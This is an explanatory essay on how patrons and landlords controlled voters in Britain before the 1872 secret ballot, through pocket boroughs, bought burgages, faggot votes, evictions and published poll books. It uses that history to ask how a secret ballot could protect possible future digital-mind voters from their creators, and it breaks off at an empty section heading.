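# Patron-controlled voters and the secret ballot, from pocket boroughs to digital minds

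## Voting in Britain before 1872, and what a digital voter would be

Until 1872 British electors chose their members of parliament (MPs) out loud. Each man told an official at a polling booth which candidates he wanted, and a clerk wrote the choice beside his name. Many of these men rented their homes or farms, or earned their wages, from somebody who cared about the result. In some towns, called pocket boroughs, the voters were so few or so dependent that one landowner, known as the patron, in effect picked the MPs. The Ballot Act of 1872 introduced the secret ballot, which was meant to stop anyone from learning how a particular person voted.

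Voters who answer to somebody else appear again in recent writing on artificial intelligence. Some philosophers think that computers may one day have minds and that those minds may have a claim to political rights. Whoever made them could have more power over them than any landlord had over a tenant. Whether a secret ballot could protect such voters depends partly on how it protected human voters and what it protected them from.

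### Counties, boroughs and the men who could vote

Most constituencies returned two MPs to the House of Commons. ECPPEC's *FAQs*, the introductory page of a research project on eighteenth-century English elections, give 245 constituencies for England in the middle of that century: 40 counties, 203 boroughs and the two universities. A borough was usually an old town, and it kept its seats even if it declined. In 1831 Manchester still had no MP of its own, while Old Sarum, the original site of Salisbury, had two, although the town had long since moved elsewhere. Decayed boroughs like Old Sarum were called "rotten" boroughs.

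In every county, an elector needed freehold property (for most purposes, land he owned) worth forty shillings (£2) a year. The figure dated from 1429–30, and inflation had made it easier to meet. In the boroughs, the rule varied from town to town. *Who could vote?* (Salmon, 2026) explains most of the old terms in the table. The electorate sizes come from History Home's *Parliament and Parliamentary Representation* and, for Bath, Gatton and Westminster, from ECPPEC's *An introduction to how many people could, and did, vote*.

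| Borough franchise | Who had the vote | Examples of size |
|---|---|---|
| Burgage | Holders of particular properties, called burgages, that carried the vote | Old Sarum 7; Malton 300 |
| Corporation | Members of the town's governing body | Bath 30 |
| Freeman | Men with the freedom of the borough, through birth, apprenticeship, gift or, in some towns, marriage | Camelford 20; London 7,000 |
| Scot and lot | Residents who paid local taxes | Gatton 2; Westminster 12,000 |
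| Householder, or "potwalloper" | Residents with a hearth of their own on which to boil a pot | St Germans 20; Northampton 1,000 |

Each voting rule gave patrons a different way to control seats. A burgage vote came with a property, so a patron could control most of the votes by buying most of the burgages. In a corporation borough, he needed the goodwill of a few dozen people at most. History Home counts 27 of these boroughs, none with more than sixty voters, and classes fifteen as pocket boroughs. Freemen were harder to control, but a corporation could admit new ones before a poll. Liverpool's corporation was accused of admitting more than 380 ahead of the election of 1734. The number of voters often mattered more than the type of franchise. Westminster and Gatton both had the scot and lot franchise, but Westminster had too many voters for any patron to control, while Gatton had few enough.

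The whole electorate of England and Wales was small. The historian Frank O'Gorman, whose estimates ECPPEC uses, puts it at about 200,000 in 1689 and 366,000 just before the reform of 1832. It grew more slowly than the population of England, nearly doubling while the population more than doubled.

Far fewer than that voted at any one election, because most seats had no contest. A candidate who saw no hope would withdraw, and the others took the seats without a formal vote (Crook and Crook, 2021, *Popular participation in elections in 19th century Britain and France*). Figures from the historian Derek Beales, which the University of Warwick reproduces, show that 106,397 people voted in England and Wales at the general election of 1826, under a third of O'Gorman's 366,000. Where a poll was held, turnout was high, averaging about 76% in ECPPEC's sample of constituencies, though the project warns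 that many of the electorate sizes used to calculate turnout are educated guesses.

### An open poll, step by step

A contest began on the hustings, a wooden platform in some central place, where supporters nominated their candidates before a crowd. The returning officer, the sheriff in a county and often the mayor in a borough, called for a show of hands. A candidate who lost the show of hands could demand a poll.

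At one such election, described in a local account from Banbury Museum, perhaps three thousand people attended the nominations in a borough of about 400 electors, and nine-tenths of those attending had no vote. The crowd shouted for two or three hours. The mayor judged that the show of hands favoured the light blue candidate, the agent for the purple and yellow party demanded a poll, and voting opened at nine the next morning. Workmen put up a hoarding no more than four feet high around the polling station, so that the public could see over it. Each voter stood outside it on a low platform, where the clerks and the crowd could watch him.

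At the booth, the clerks asked the elector to confirm who he was and what qualified him to vote, sometimes on oath. He might also have to swear allegiance to the Crown or swear that he had taken no bribe. The candidates' agents stood by and could challenge him. Pratt's *Poll Lists and Elections, 1741-1868* describes Yorkshire booths where each candidate had a clerk to check the record, an agent to object to doubtful votes, and a messenger to take the doubtful voter before assessors.

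Then he named his choice. In a constituency with two seats he had two votes, both cast on the same visit. He could give both to allies (voting "straight"), divide them between rivals (a "split"), or use only one so as not to help anyone else (a "plumper"). *Elections before the secret ballot* (Salmon, 2013) gives an example of what a voter said: "I give a plumper for James Gordon". The clerk recorded the choice in the poll book, and officials announced running totals to the people waiting outside. Polling could last for days, and at Westminster in 1784 it lasted forty. Parliament capped it at fifteen days in 1785 and had cut it to one by the 1850s.

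The written record mattered as much as the spoken vote. Green's *Poll Books* traces the legal duty to keep this record to an Act of 1696. At a county poll, the sheriff's clerks had to record each freeholder's name, the place of his freehold and the candidates he voted for. Anyone could have a copy for the cost of writing it out. Printers soon sold poll books to the public, and Green thinks a typical borough edition may have cost sixpence. A landlord could learn how people had voted without attending the poll, and some readers used the books to decide whom to punish.

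Respectable opinion defended open voting. Most people had no vote, and many thought that an elector held his on behalf of the whole community, which could fairly expect to see how he used it. John Stuart Mill believed that open voting encouraged a sense of public duty. But Peter Keeling, in History Today's *Voting Before the Secret Ballot*, finds its staunchest defenders among landowners anxious to keep what they called their "legitimate influence". Open voting could also work against landowners, because it exposed electors to pressure from anyone who could make their lives harder, rich or poor. In 1828, Irish Catholics without votes pressed electors into returning Daniel O'Connell.

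### The reforms of 1832 to 1883

According to Open University's *Parliamentary reform*, in 1832 Parliament abolished 56 boroughs that had few voters or were controlled by landed interests. That year it also gave the borough vote to men who held property worth £10 a year. In 1867 it expanded the electorate of England and Wales from about one million men to two million, according to UK Parliament's *1832 The Great Reform Act*. In 1872 it replaced the spoken vote with a secret ballot paper. In 1883 it passed the Corrupt and Illegal Practices Act, which Keeling credits with the first serious reduction in electoral malpractice.

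The first of these reforms did less for independent voting than its fame suggests. Salmon (2025), in *The 1832 Reform Act*, puts the gain across the United Kingdom at around 314,000 electors, which raised the share of adult men with a vote from about 11% to 18%. But many working men lost their votes, because Parliament also struck off non-resident voters and some kinds of freemen. In the boroughs, at least one existing voter lost his vote for every three new voters. Maldon's electorate fell from more than 3,000 to 716. Many pocket boroughs survived the Act, which also formally confined the vote to "male persons" for the first time.

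In the counties, Parliament gave the vote to men who occupied land at a rent of £50 a year or more. They included tenants-at-will, who were substantial farmers but had no lease, so a landlord could remove them. The reform therefore increased the number of dependent voters as it enlarged the electorate. Someone with an interest in how these men voted could take away their home, land, job or customers.

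The system did not become uniform either. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK*, has built a new dataset of registered voters for every constituency between 1832 and 1868. He finds that at most 16.6% of adult men were registered at the general election of 1847, and probably nearer 15%, since some men qualified in more than one place. The maximum was 20.8% in England and 7.5% in Ireland, and in County Mayo it was one man in fifty. In 1868, after the second round of reform, the figure was 39.2% in Wales and 15.9% in Ireland. When secret voting began in 1872, voters were still a minority of adult men, and no woman could vote for an MP.

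### Digital minds and digital voters

A digital mind is a computer system that has a mind, though definitions differ on what that requires. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, count only systems capable of subjective experience, meaning that it would feel like something to be one. This excludes a program that feels nothing, however clever it is. A sufficiently faithful simulation of a human brain might qualify, and so might an AI program built quite differently.

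A digital voter is a digital mind with a legal right to vote. No AI system has that right, and researchers dispute whether any current system has experiences.

Caviola and Saad asked 67 people in February and March 2025 how likely digital minds were. The group included specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, forecasters and philosophers. The median answer was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that one will ever be created. The median respondent gave a 4.5% chance that one would exist by 2025. For 2030 the figure was 20%, and it doubled to 40% for 2040, then rose more slowly to 50% for 2050 and 65% for 2100. Those who thought digital minds possible mostly reasoned that experience depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Doubters said that experience may need living tissue, or that no computation is enough to produce it.

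Respondents disagreed a good deal around these medians. For 2040, the median was 50.5% among specialists in digital minds, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took the subject seriously. They point to a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in which AI researchers and members of the American public both gave 2050 as the year by which such systems were as likely as not. That makes the 2025 figures look less eccentric, but the agreement is weak evidence because these are guesses about a question nobody yet knows how to test.

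The respondents also expected companies to be the main producers of digital minds in the first decade. If the first digital minds arrived by 2040 through machine learning, the median forecast was that within five years they would have as much capacity for welfare, meaning for being well or badly off, as a billion humans. Respondents expected public support for full civil rights for digital minds to still be limited after ten years. By these forecasts, digital minds would exist well before they could vote. Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for digital minds or digital voters. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), want work on institutions for the rights of digital beings to start early, because they expect events to move too fast for the usual trial and error.

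### One person, one vote, and minds made to order

Giving every person one vote is a workable way of sharing power partly because nobody can quickly produce voters who share their views. Parents need about two decades to raise a voter, who may then disagree with them. The creator of a digital mind might copy it quickly and cheaply, and if the original favoured a cause, the copies would start out favouring it too. If each copy had a vote, a rich enough party could gain a majority by paying for the computers to run them.

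In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman "very tentatively" propose that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They count as an AI's creators both its original developer and anyone who causes a particular copy of it to run, so a company that trained a system and a campaign that ran a million copies would both count as creators.

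Bostrom and Shulman suggest as a principle that two beings with the same functions and the same experience have the same moral status, whatever their origin. This is a natural argument for giving a human's vote to any mind that thinks and feels as a human does, but they deny that equal status settles every question of treatment. The law might still limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, since otherwise it would reward the crime.

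Their argument depends heavily on the word "reliably". If a million copies support a party because their creator will delete any copy that does not, the creator has to find out how each one voted, as a landlord did before he could evict a tenant for voting the wrong way. A ballot that really hid the vote would weaken that threat. If the copies instead support the party because their creator made them want it to win, they would vote for it even if the ballot were secret. In either case, there would be a million of them. Which forms of control over voters does a secret ballot defeat?

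## How patrons owned seats and created voters

A patron who owned the votes in a borough had little reason to watch how people cast them, because he had already chosen voters who would elect the members he wanted. The open poll in such a borough was a formality, and making it secret would not have changed that.

Few patrons had that much control everywhere they had an interest. In 1793 the Society of the Friends of the People, a club of parliamentary reformers, distinguished nomination from influence in *The State of the Representation of England and Wales*. Nomination, as at Old Sarum, meant absolute authority over the result, usually because the patron owned the borough or because a small corporation full of his dependents did the voting. Influence, as at Chester, was a looser hold over voters who had grown used to taking the patron's recommendation and followed it from fear, self-interest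 or an inability to resist.

### Buying a borough

In a burgage borough a rich man could buy the result years in advance.

A patron had to know whether the property he was buying was a burgage, which carried a vote. People usually identified burgages from old rent rolls, local tradition and memory, according to *Aspects of the English electoral system 1800-50, with special reference to Yorkshire* (Pack, 1995). In some towns owning a burgage was enough to qualify a voter, in others he had to occupy it, and at Knaresborough the building had to be in good repair.

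To control a borough like Cockermouth in Cumberland, a patron needed a majority of its burgages, the properties that carried votes. *The Making of a Pocket Borough* (Beckett 1980) describes how Sir James Lowther got one. In the last week of September 1756, he spent more than £58,000 on 134 burgages. With the 24 he already owned, this gave him well over half of the borough's roughly 277 votes. The Earl of Egremont, whose family had long had the most influence there, was left with 75 burgages and no hope of winning. Lowther paid about £430 per burgage, while the Duke of Somerset had paid £137 each for five a decade earlier. The price had tripled, though the value of land in Cockermouth had not, because burgages were worth far more to a buyer who could use them to complete a majority.

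Beckett connects purchases like this with the Septennial Act of 1716, which let a parliament last seven years instead of three. Contests became more expensive, and the loser of a close one would almost certainly petition the Commons to overturn the result. A patron with a clear majority of the burgages avoided both costs. But he had to watch the total number of votes, because owners could split burgages to create more. Cockermouth had 184 voters in 1701, before splitting raised the number to 277.

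Lowther owned 158 burgages but could not cast 158 votes himself. An owner like him had to put other men's names on the property. In January 1831 The Spectator described how rich owners made friends, relatives or dependents the legal holders during an election. At Midhurst in Sussex, according to *Midhurst (UK Parliament constituency)*, nobody lived on the holdings that carried the vote, and large upright stones marked them in the fields. When an election approached, Viscount Montagu assigned a few of the holdings to his servants, who elected the members he wanted and then transferred the property back to him. The Earl of Egremont later bought the borough for £40,000 and used it to seat two of his younger brothers.

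A patron who had no brothers to put in Parliament could sell his seats. Montagu's heir let the Treasury choose both members for Midhurst in return for a pension. According to Spartacus Educational's *Pocket Boroughs*, the banker Thomas Coutts bought a seat at Boroughbridge from the Duke of Newcastle for £4,000 in 1797 and gave it to his son-in-law, the reformer Sir Francis Burdett.

Where two patrons had large holdings in a borough, they could agree to choose one member each. The Earls of Thanet and the Lowthers did this at Appleby in Westmorland. Thanet broke the agreement in 1754, which led to an expensive election and several petitions before the two sides settled again in 1756. Pack records no poll there in 1806 or 1818. One of Appleby's members, Sir Philip Francis, told his wife that he had been "unanimously elected by one elector". There was no other candidate and nobody demanded a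 poll, so apparently only one voter had to turn up, though the borough still had 99 voters in 1831.

### Old Sarum

Old Sarum changed hands repeatedly for well over a century, and its price rose as its voters disappeared. Victoria County History's *Old Salisbury* (1962) records ten or eleven voters in 1625. A patron then still needed the support of the freeholders who occupied the burgages, and the Earl of Pembroke was dealing in burgages to increase his votes. In 1692 the trustees of the late Earl of Salisbury sold the whole estate to Thomas Pitt for £1,000.

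By 1754 the Pitts owned every burgage, according to ECPPEC's *Rotten Boroughs*. Owning the site may also have let them choose the bailiff, who acted as returning officer and could rule on disputed votes. Thomas Pitt seems to have been bailiff himself in 1708.

The borough had three voters in 1728, about seven for much of the later eighteenth century and three again in 1831. None of them had to live there. A reporter for The Times who visited in 1830 found a mound with bushes on top and a good crop of wheat and barley, but no trace of a house. The voters met in a field below the mound, under an elm known as the Parliament Tree. In the borough's last years, somebody put up a tent for the returning officer.

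The Pitts treated the constituency like any other asset. They mortgaged the estate in 1760, and a later Thomas Pitt "pawned" the borough to the Treasury, which named both members in 1761. In the early 1800s the family sold it to the Earl of Caledon, an Irish landowner, for a reported £60,000. The land and manorial rights brought in £700 a year at most, so Caledon paid more than 85 years' income, most of which must have been for the seats. He gave the seats to two cousins and, according to ECPPEC, used the borough to support his family's trading interests in India.

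### Corporations, ratepayers and government jobs

Patrons controlled corporation boroughs through the corporation's members, because there was no deed to buy. The members of a closed corporation filled their own vacancies, so once a patron's friends had a majority, they could keep it for as long as they stayed loyal. In 1831 Truro had 1,576 houses and 25 voters. Buckingham had 740 houses and eleven voters, few enough for a patron to find jobs and favours for them all.

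The corporation in turn had power over everyone else in the town. Its members sat as magistrates, granted or refused licences, handed out charity and supervised the poor rates. They also chose the returning officer. The Society of the Friends of the People thought that in nine corporate towns out of ten the corporation picked at least one of the two MPs. If so, control of those seats depended on who influenced the corporation.

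Ratepayers were harder to manage, unless the patron owned their houses. At Dorchester the Earl of Shaftesbury owned about half the town. To be sure of the rest, he leased derelict plots to his friends at election time, which gave them the vote. At Minehead in Somerset a pamphleteer accused the Luttrells of arranging the town's economic decline to keep their political power. The accusation may be unfair, but the family did have a motive, since every new household added a voter they did not yet control.

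A small electorate did not guarantee a patron his seats. Stockbridge in Hampshire had about a hundred voters, and *The Stockbridge Elections* reports that they sold their votes quite openly from 1680 to 1832. At Wootton Bassett, Joseph Pitt paid £22,000 for the patron's position and then had to pay each of his voters 20 to 45 guineas. These voters could have sold to somebody else at the next election, unlike Lord Caledon's voters at Old Sarum.

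In dockyard towns the patron could be the government. The Admiralty decided who worked in the yards and who supplied them, and the electorate could be tiny, as at Portsmouth, where the Society counted 60 voters. The Society listed only five towns under the Treasury, but it warned that this was too few, because where a private patron held a government post, it had listed his name instead of the government's.

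### Faggot votes

Montagu's servants and Shaftesbury's friends had what people came to call faggot votes. A patron gave them a property qualification in name only so that they could vote as he wished. In the English counties, a landowner could do the same by dividing land worth £20 a year into ten forty-shilling freeholds and transferring them to ten friends. On paper, each friend was as well qualified to vote as a farmer who had bought his own field.

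In Scottish counties, the vote belonged to men who held land of a certain value directly from the Crown. Scots law treated this feudal title, called the superiority, as separate from the right to farm the land or collect its rent. A great landowner could therefore create voters by granting the superiority over parts of his estate to friends, relatives or lawyers, often only for their lifetimes, while keeping the farms and the rents. Contemporaries called these votes nominal or fictitious. Only a handful of freeholders voted in these counties, according to *Mapping the State*, a history of the 1832 electoral map, so a few dozen such votes could decide who won.

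The maker of a faggot vote picked a man who already agreed with him or who could be trusted to return a favour, so he did not need threats, whereas a landlord might have to threaten a tenant with eviction to get his vote. The creator of a digital mind might go further and decide what the voter wanted. Because faggot votes did not depend on threats, they survived the end of open voting. In 1879, seven years after the Ballot Act, William Gladstone complained that his opponents in Midlothian were manufacturing them against him.

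### How many seats patrons controlled

The Society of the Friends of the People calculated that 162 patrons and the Treasury returned 306 of the 513 members for England and Wales. It put 172 of these seats under nomination and 134 under influence. T. H. B. Oldfield, a reformer who wrote histories of the boroughs, counted 359. Modern historians have usually found fewer. Phillips (1979), in *The Structure of Electoral Politics in Unreformed England*, compares the main counts, including those of Sir Lewis Namier and Ian Christie.

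| Who counted | Date | Controlled seats | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namier | 1761 | 235 | Leaves out the counties |
| Christie | 1780 | 240 | Namier's standards |
| Society of the Friends of the People | 1790 | 306 | Includes Wales and the counties |
| The same list, adjusted by Phillips | 1790 | 264 | Leaves out Wales and the counties |
| Oldfield | Published 1794 | 359 | Disagrees with the Society on many boroughs |

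Much of the gap between the reformers' and the historians' totals exists because they counted different seats. Namier left out the counties on principle. Phillips gives the total on the Society's list as 309, which falls to 264 once he removes the county and Welsh seats. That is still about two-thirds of the English borough seats. Some of the remaining difference may be real growth, since the counts describe different elections. Between 1761 and 1780 the number of seats in private hands rose from 205 to 221, while the government's share fell.

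Whether a patron controlled a borough can be a matter of judgement. Historians have variously said that Lord Rockingham had influence at Maidstone in 1768, that Lord Aylesford did, and that nobody could guarantee the result. It is not clear whether the government or the Duke of Dorset controlled Hythe. Fourteen boroughs had frequent contests even though a patron controlled them at some point in the century. A patron might also control only one of a borough's two seats. John Robinson, who managed elections for the government, thought at least 116 boroughs were open in 1780. Christie's figure for that year implies that at most about 80 had both seats free, so Robinson was probably counting some that were half controlled or that a patron had to fight for.

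The Society wanted reform and so had a reason to exaggerate, but Phillips thinks its list is cautious if anything. He checked it against another historian's list for Wiltshire, and the two lists disagreed about four boroughs. The History of Parliament, the standard modern reference work on members and constituencies, supported the Society on three, and the evidence on the fourth was too thin to settle it. Oldfield's 359 looks too high. A figure of about 240 to 260 English borough seats for the 1780s seems safest, though it mixes places like Old Sarum with places where the patron usually got his way.

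These seats had very few voters. The Society counted 11,075 voters who elected 257 members, a bare majority of the members for England and Wales. Phillips estimates that the 33 largest boroughs alone had about 70,200 voters.

There is little sign that patrons were losing control of seats before 1832. In 1827 the Tory politician John Wilson Croker sent George Canning, who was forming a government, a list of 150 seats that peers controlled, including nine held by Lord Lonsdale, of the Lowther family. Croker argued that nobody could govern without these peers.

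### The case for nomination, and the reformers' answer

Many intelligent people thought the system worked well. The best argument for the nomination boroughs came from Robert Jenkinson, who later became prime minister as Lord Liverpool. *Mapping the State* recounts that he argued in 1792 that country gentlemen were too independent, and too busy with their estates, to want the work of government. Merchants had businesses to run and tended to enter Parliament too late in life to learn it. He concluded that the country needed professional men, such as lawyers and officers, who seldom had the land or local connections to win an open seat. A patron could give them one of his own. Jenkinson thought these men were also useful mediators, who had recently stopped either the landed or the commercial members from dictating the price of corn.

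Defenders of the system could cite Edmund Burke, Charles James Fox and both William Pitts as men who had needed a borough owner's help. The elder Pitt sat for Old Sarum, but that was his own family's borough, so he already had connections.

They also argued that Manchester did not need its own MPs, because every MP was supposed to represent the whole nation and the Commons contained men who understood every important interest in it. *Mapping the State* draws on the work of the historian Paul Langford, who thinks this was reasonably true of England. Most people lived within a few miles of property that some MP owned, and members with business in the unrepresented towns looked after those towns' interests. Even most of the MPs who had bought their seats attended to their constituents' interests.

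The reformers replied that able men needed patrons largely because elections cost so much. The Society estimated that a candidate would spend £18 16s to bring one voter 250 miles to the poll and maintain him there. At Bristol, the non-resident voters alone could cost nearly £9,800. A clever lawyer could not pay that, so he sought a duke's patronage, which he might not need if Parliament made elections cheaper.

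Henry Brougham, a reforming lawyer of the kind Jenkinson had in mind, entered the Commons for Camelford in 1810 because the Duke of Bedford controlled its 31 voters. He stayed dependent on the duke, and when Bedford sold the borough for £32,000 two years later, Brougham had to look for another seat.

The small boroughs that gave seats to talented men also gave them to rich ones. Francis Basset, the member for Penryn, defended these boroughs in 1783 by saying that men with interests in Jamaica or Bengal needed them because they had no local support in England. By the 1820s more than thirty MPs in each parliament owed their wealth mainly to Caribbean slave plantations. Burke and Fox are evidence that patrons sometimes chose well, but they are a small sample of famous men, and the voters of a borough like Camelford could not remove a patron who chose badly.

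Manchester and Birmingham had not petitioned for members, and the Society thought this was because they had looked at the towns that already had them. In places like Bristol and Newcastle, the parties had agreed to take one seat each to avoid another ruinous contest, and voters were giving up half their choice to be spared one.

### Laws against made votes

Parliament had been trying to stop people from manufacturing votes since the seventeenth century. The 1696 Act that made sheriffs record the county poll also voided any conveyance made to split property and multiply votes, and allowed only one vote per house. But a sham gift could look identical to a real one on paper, and in a burgage borough a patron could hand over a whole burgage without splitting anything.

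In 1711 Parliament tried a cleverer rule for the English counties. If a landowner transferred property to a voter on the voter's private promise to return it, the courts were to ignore the promise and let the voter keep the land. Anyone who took part could be fined £40. The rule should have deterred landowners from using strangers, but it was much less of a threat to careful landowners, who already used a brother or a steward.

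Oaths had a similar weakness, because they relied on the consciences of men whom the patron had chosen for their loyalty. An English freeholder could be made to swear that nobody had granted him his land fraudulently to give him a vote. From 1734 a Scottish freeholder could be made to swear that his title was not "nominal or fictitious". Some men refused and lost their votes, while others swore, reasoning that the title deed was really theirs.

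Parliament also made new voters wait. A man who had bought his freedom of a borough could not vote for twelve months, and an inhabitant needed six months' residence. The Society described how one candidate got round the residence rule at Seaford in Sussex. When Parliament was dissolved in June 1790, 26 of his supporters were seventeen days short of their six months. The returning officer waited until the eighth day, the latest the law allowed, to open the poll. Although there were fewer than ninety voters, the candidate's friends spent nine days on legal argument and on all six oaths the law let them demand. The 26 then voted, and he won. In March 1792 a Commons committee gave the seat to his opponent, who had been kept out of it for nearly two years.

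Parliament could also take votes away from dependent men. In 1782 it barred customs and excise officers from voting, because the government could dismiss them, but not the dockyard workers. A more promising method was to add so many voters that nobody could control them all. After a scandal at New Shoreham, Parliament gave the vote in 1771 to every forty-shilling freeholder in the surrounding district, and it did much the same at Cricklade in 1782 and East Retford in 1830. But it dealt with boroughs one at a time, and only after someone had proved corruption, so this method did not threaten a patron like Lowther, who had bought his burgages openly and bribed nobody.

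The Reform Act of 1832 weakened patrons in a different way, by abolishing boroughs because they were small. These included Old Sarum, Gatton, Appleby, Mitchell and Minehead, and patrons could not restore them with oaths or tricks with deeds. In the boroughs that remained, the new £10 voters had to occupy their property and live in or near the town, so a patron could no longer make his servant a voter for an afternoon. Existing voters could keep their old rights under certain conditions, and Pack finds burgage-holders still on the Cockermouth register in the late 1830s.

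But Cockermouth survived, as did Midhurst, Morpeth, Woodstock, Tavistock and Calne. Calne, whose patrons were the Lansdowne family, lost one of its two seats in 1832 and kept the other until 1885, according to British History Online's *Calne*. Its last member was a Lansdowne. The government extended the boundaries of the smallest surviving boroughs into the countryside to give them enough voters. The nearest great landowner often owned the farms there. He now had to rely on householders and tenants he had not picked, but he could still read their votes in the poll book.

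## How landlords and employers directed votes cast in public

A landlord who had not chosen his voters had to tell them which candidate he wanted, get them to the poll, find out how they had voted and punish disobedience. Open voting showed him their choices. His agent, who ran the estate and collected the rents, handled most of the other tasks.

### From the landlord's wish to the poll book

Some landlords stated their terms bluntly. In 1826 the fourth Duke of Newcastle wrote to his agent at Newark in Nottinghamshire that the rule would be "no votes no houses". Gaunt quotes the letter in *A Great Electioneer and His Motives Reconsidered*.

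A landlord or his agent often called on each tenant before the election and asked him to promise his vote. This canvass gave the landlord time to change minds. Cragoe (1998), in *The Anatomy of an Eviction Campaign*, describes a canvass on one Anglesey estate in 1837. Sir James Williams learned that his tenants had all promised to vote for the Liberal, William Owen Stanley, and told his agent that this was unacceptable. The agent visited every tenant, and on polling day they voted for the Conservative. The story comes from Stanley's journal, so it is one candidate's account of his opponents.

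Agents used the poll books from earlier elections to decide which voters to reward and which to pressure, as Salmon explains. After 1832 they could also try to have known opponents struck off at the registration courts, which revised the list of voters each year. A man who often changed sides might face objections from both parties. The system worked less well on newly qualified voters, who had no past votes for agents to look up and in some years made up as much as a third of the electorate.

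On polling day tenants often went to the booth in a group with the landlord or his agent. Estate owners in rural Chile were still voting alongside their workers in the 1950s. In Britain, an agent could afterwards compare the poll book with the promises voters had made. John Powell, a London barrister, stood at Weymouth in 1868 because a number of electors had signed a request for him to stand. He came last with 452 votes. According to Green, he then published the signers' names and how each had voted.

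Some rewards were small and regular, such as the coal Newcastle gave his Newark tenants every Christmas. Landlords usually punished tenants by giving them notice to quit or raising their rent. After an election in Merioneth in 1859, Liberals accused two landowners of evicting twelve tenants between them, and accused one of them of raising the rents of others who had merely stayed neutral. Both denied it.

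A landlord could more easily deny evicting tenants over their votes if he left the evictions to his agent. Electors at St Mawes in Cornwall complained to the House of Lords that they had been evicted from their homes for voting against the Duke of Buckingham's nominees. The duke said he was incapable of tolerating such oppression. Hansard's *St Mawes Election Influence of Peers* records that the electors then produced a notice indicating that his agents had acted under a power of attorney.

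### What a tenant could lose

Many farmers rented by the year, and their landlord could decline to renew without giving a reason, so he did not have to prove fault or admit that he was punishing a vote. A farmer who lost his tenancy might also lose the money he had spent improving the land. John Davies, a Baptist minister who lost his farm in Cardiganshire after the election of 1868, said he had spent £45 on hay, straw and fertiliser and that his landlord would not repay him.

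Unpaid rent gave landlords another hold over tenants. Many Welsh landowners let large arrears build up, and on the Bute estate in Glamorgan the managers generally evicted tenants for debt only after three years. Irish custom let tenants pay their rent late, a delay known as the "hanging gale". This leniency helped tenants in a bad year, but it also let a landlord ruin a tenant by demanding rent already owed. The historian K. T. Hoppen argues that some Irish landlords punished votes this way, which made political evictions look like ordinary ones.

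A low rent had a similar effect, because a tenant who paid less than his farm was worth had something to lose. At Cefngrugos in Cardiganshire, Morgan Jones rented a farm for well under its new valuation. His landlord later asked for the full rent, and Jones lost the farm when he refused. The landlord said this had nothing to do with Jones's Liberal vote. Whether or not that was true, the landlord could withdraw the discount whenever he liked.

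Many of these farmers first got a county vote in 1832, when Parliament extended it to £50 tenants under the Chandos clause. The Marquess of Chandos, son of the duke accused over St Mawes, had won this amendment to the Reform Bill in 1831 despite government opposition. A landowner who wanted more votes in his county now had less need of faggot votes, because his larger tenants qualified by renting from him.

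In 1841, the Conservative politician Lord Stanley said that people forecast a county election by counting the great landowners and "weighing the number of occupiers under them" (quoted in Baland and Robinson, *Land and Power*, 2006).

### The Newark evictions

The Duke of Newcastle's quarrel with his tenants at Newark began when he fell out with his cousin, Sir William Henry Clinton, one of the borough's two MPs. In early 1829 Clinton decided to support Catholic emancipation, which would allow Catholics to sit in Parliament. The duke detested the measure, and Clinton gave up the seat. The duke replaced him with Michael Thomas Sadler, a talented opponent of emancipation who had no connection with the town. Thomas Wilde, a lawyer, stood against Sadler as an independent and lost, but received 587 votes.

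The University of Nottingham dates the duke's decision to evict to September, about six months after the by-election. Gaunt puts the number of tenants evicted at about three dozen. In 1830 the MP Charles Poulett Thomson brought the town's complaint to the Commons, and Hansard's *Borough of Newark Duke of Newcastle* reports his speech. He claimed that every Wilde voter who held land from the duke had received a notice to quit, with one exception. He said this man had told the agent that he voted for Wilde by mistake, and the agent replied that the notice was then a mistake too.

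Thomson was speaking for the duke's opponents, but his account of where the duke's power came from is convincing. The duke owned only 200 of Newark's roughly 2,000 houses, but he also leased 960 acres from the Crown, which formed a belt around three-quarters of the town. He let most of this land by the year, in small plots, to men who had votes. The petitioners admitted that he charged what would normally be "full average rents", but his tenants still depended on him because the town had no common pasture and a tradesman who needed ground nearby had almost nobody else to rent it from.

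This control cost the duke money. Four acres near the town had recently sold for £1,000 an acre, but nobody would build on land they might lose within a year. The petitioners said that Newark could not expand and that its poorer residents were crowding into unhealthy courts and alleys. They thought the borough was worth more to the duke than he could gain by improving the land.

The Duke of Newcastle defended evicting tenants for their votes by asking in a public letter whether he was "not to do what I will with my own", a phrase that reformers repeated for years. He did not claim that the tenants had farmed badly or fallen behind with the rent.

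Control of Newark remained contested after the evictions. The duke's alliance with the other large property owners broke down in 1830, and at the 1831 election Wilde pushed the duke's candidate into third place. The duke recovered the following year, when the young William Gladstone stood with his support. UK Parliament's *UK general election results 1832* gives Gladstone 887 votes and puts Wilde third with 726. The duke's agent had predicted something like this, calculating that the duke's side would have a majority of about 140 once the Reform Act had reduced Newark's electorate from about 1,600 to 600. He had to know how individual men voted to make that forecast.

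### Shopkeepers and their customers

In towns, employers and customers could often punish a man for his vote. History Today describes nineteenth-century businessmen using their authority in mills and factories to control their workers' votes, much as landlords did with tenants. Customers who disliked a shopkeeper's vote could shop elsewhere, a practice contemporaries called exclusive dealing.

Printed poll books made it easy to organise boycotts based on how people voted. A defeated candidate at Banbury in 1835 promised to publish the name, address and trade of every voter, so "that every farmer may know with whom he ought or ought not to deal". After the Warrington election of 1841, somebody printed *The Black List*, which named the town's Conservative tradesmen.

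After a by-election at Devizes in Wiltshire in February 1844, the town's Conservative newspaper published a list of how people had voted. A week later, its reforming rival accused it of encouraging exclusive dealing, but printed the names again. It added that readers might fairly regard those who had voted for the Conservative as enemies of "the middle and lower classes". Only 211 men had voted at the Devizes by-election of 1838, so a shopkeeper could expect his customers to notice how he had voted.

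Green's examples are threats and published lists, which do not show how many tradesmen lost business. The pressure probably worked differently from a landlord's, because a landlord could take away a man's whole living, while an offended customer could take away only his own trade. But a shopkeeper with customers in both parties would offend somebody whichever way he voted, and many of those customers had no vote of their own.

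### Why landlords could supply votes cheaply

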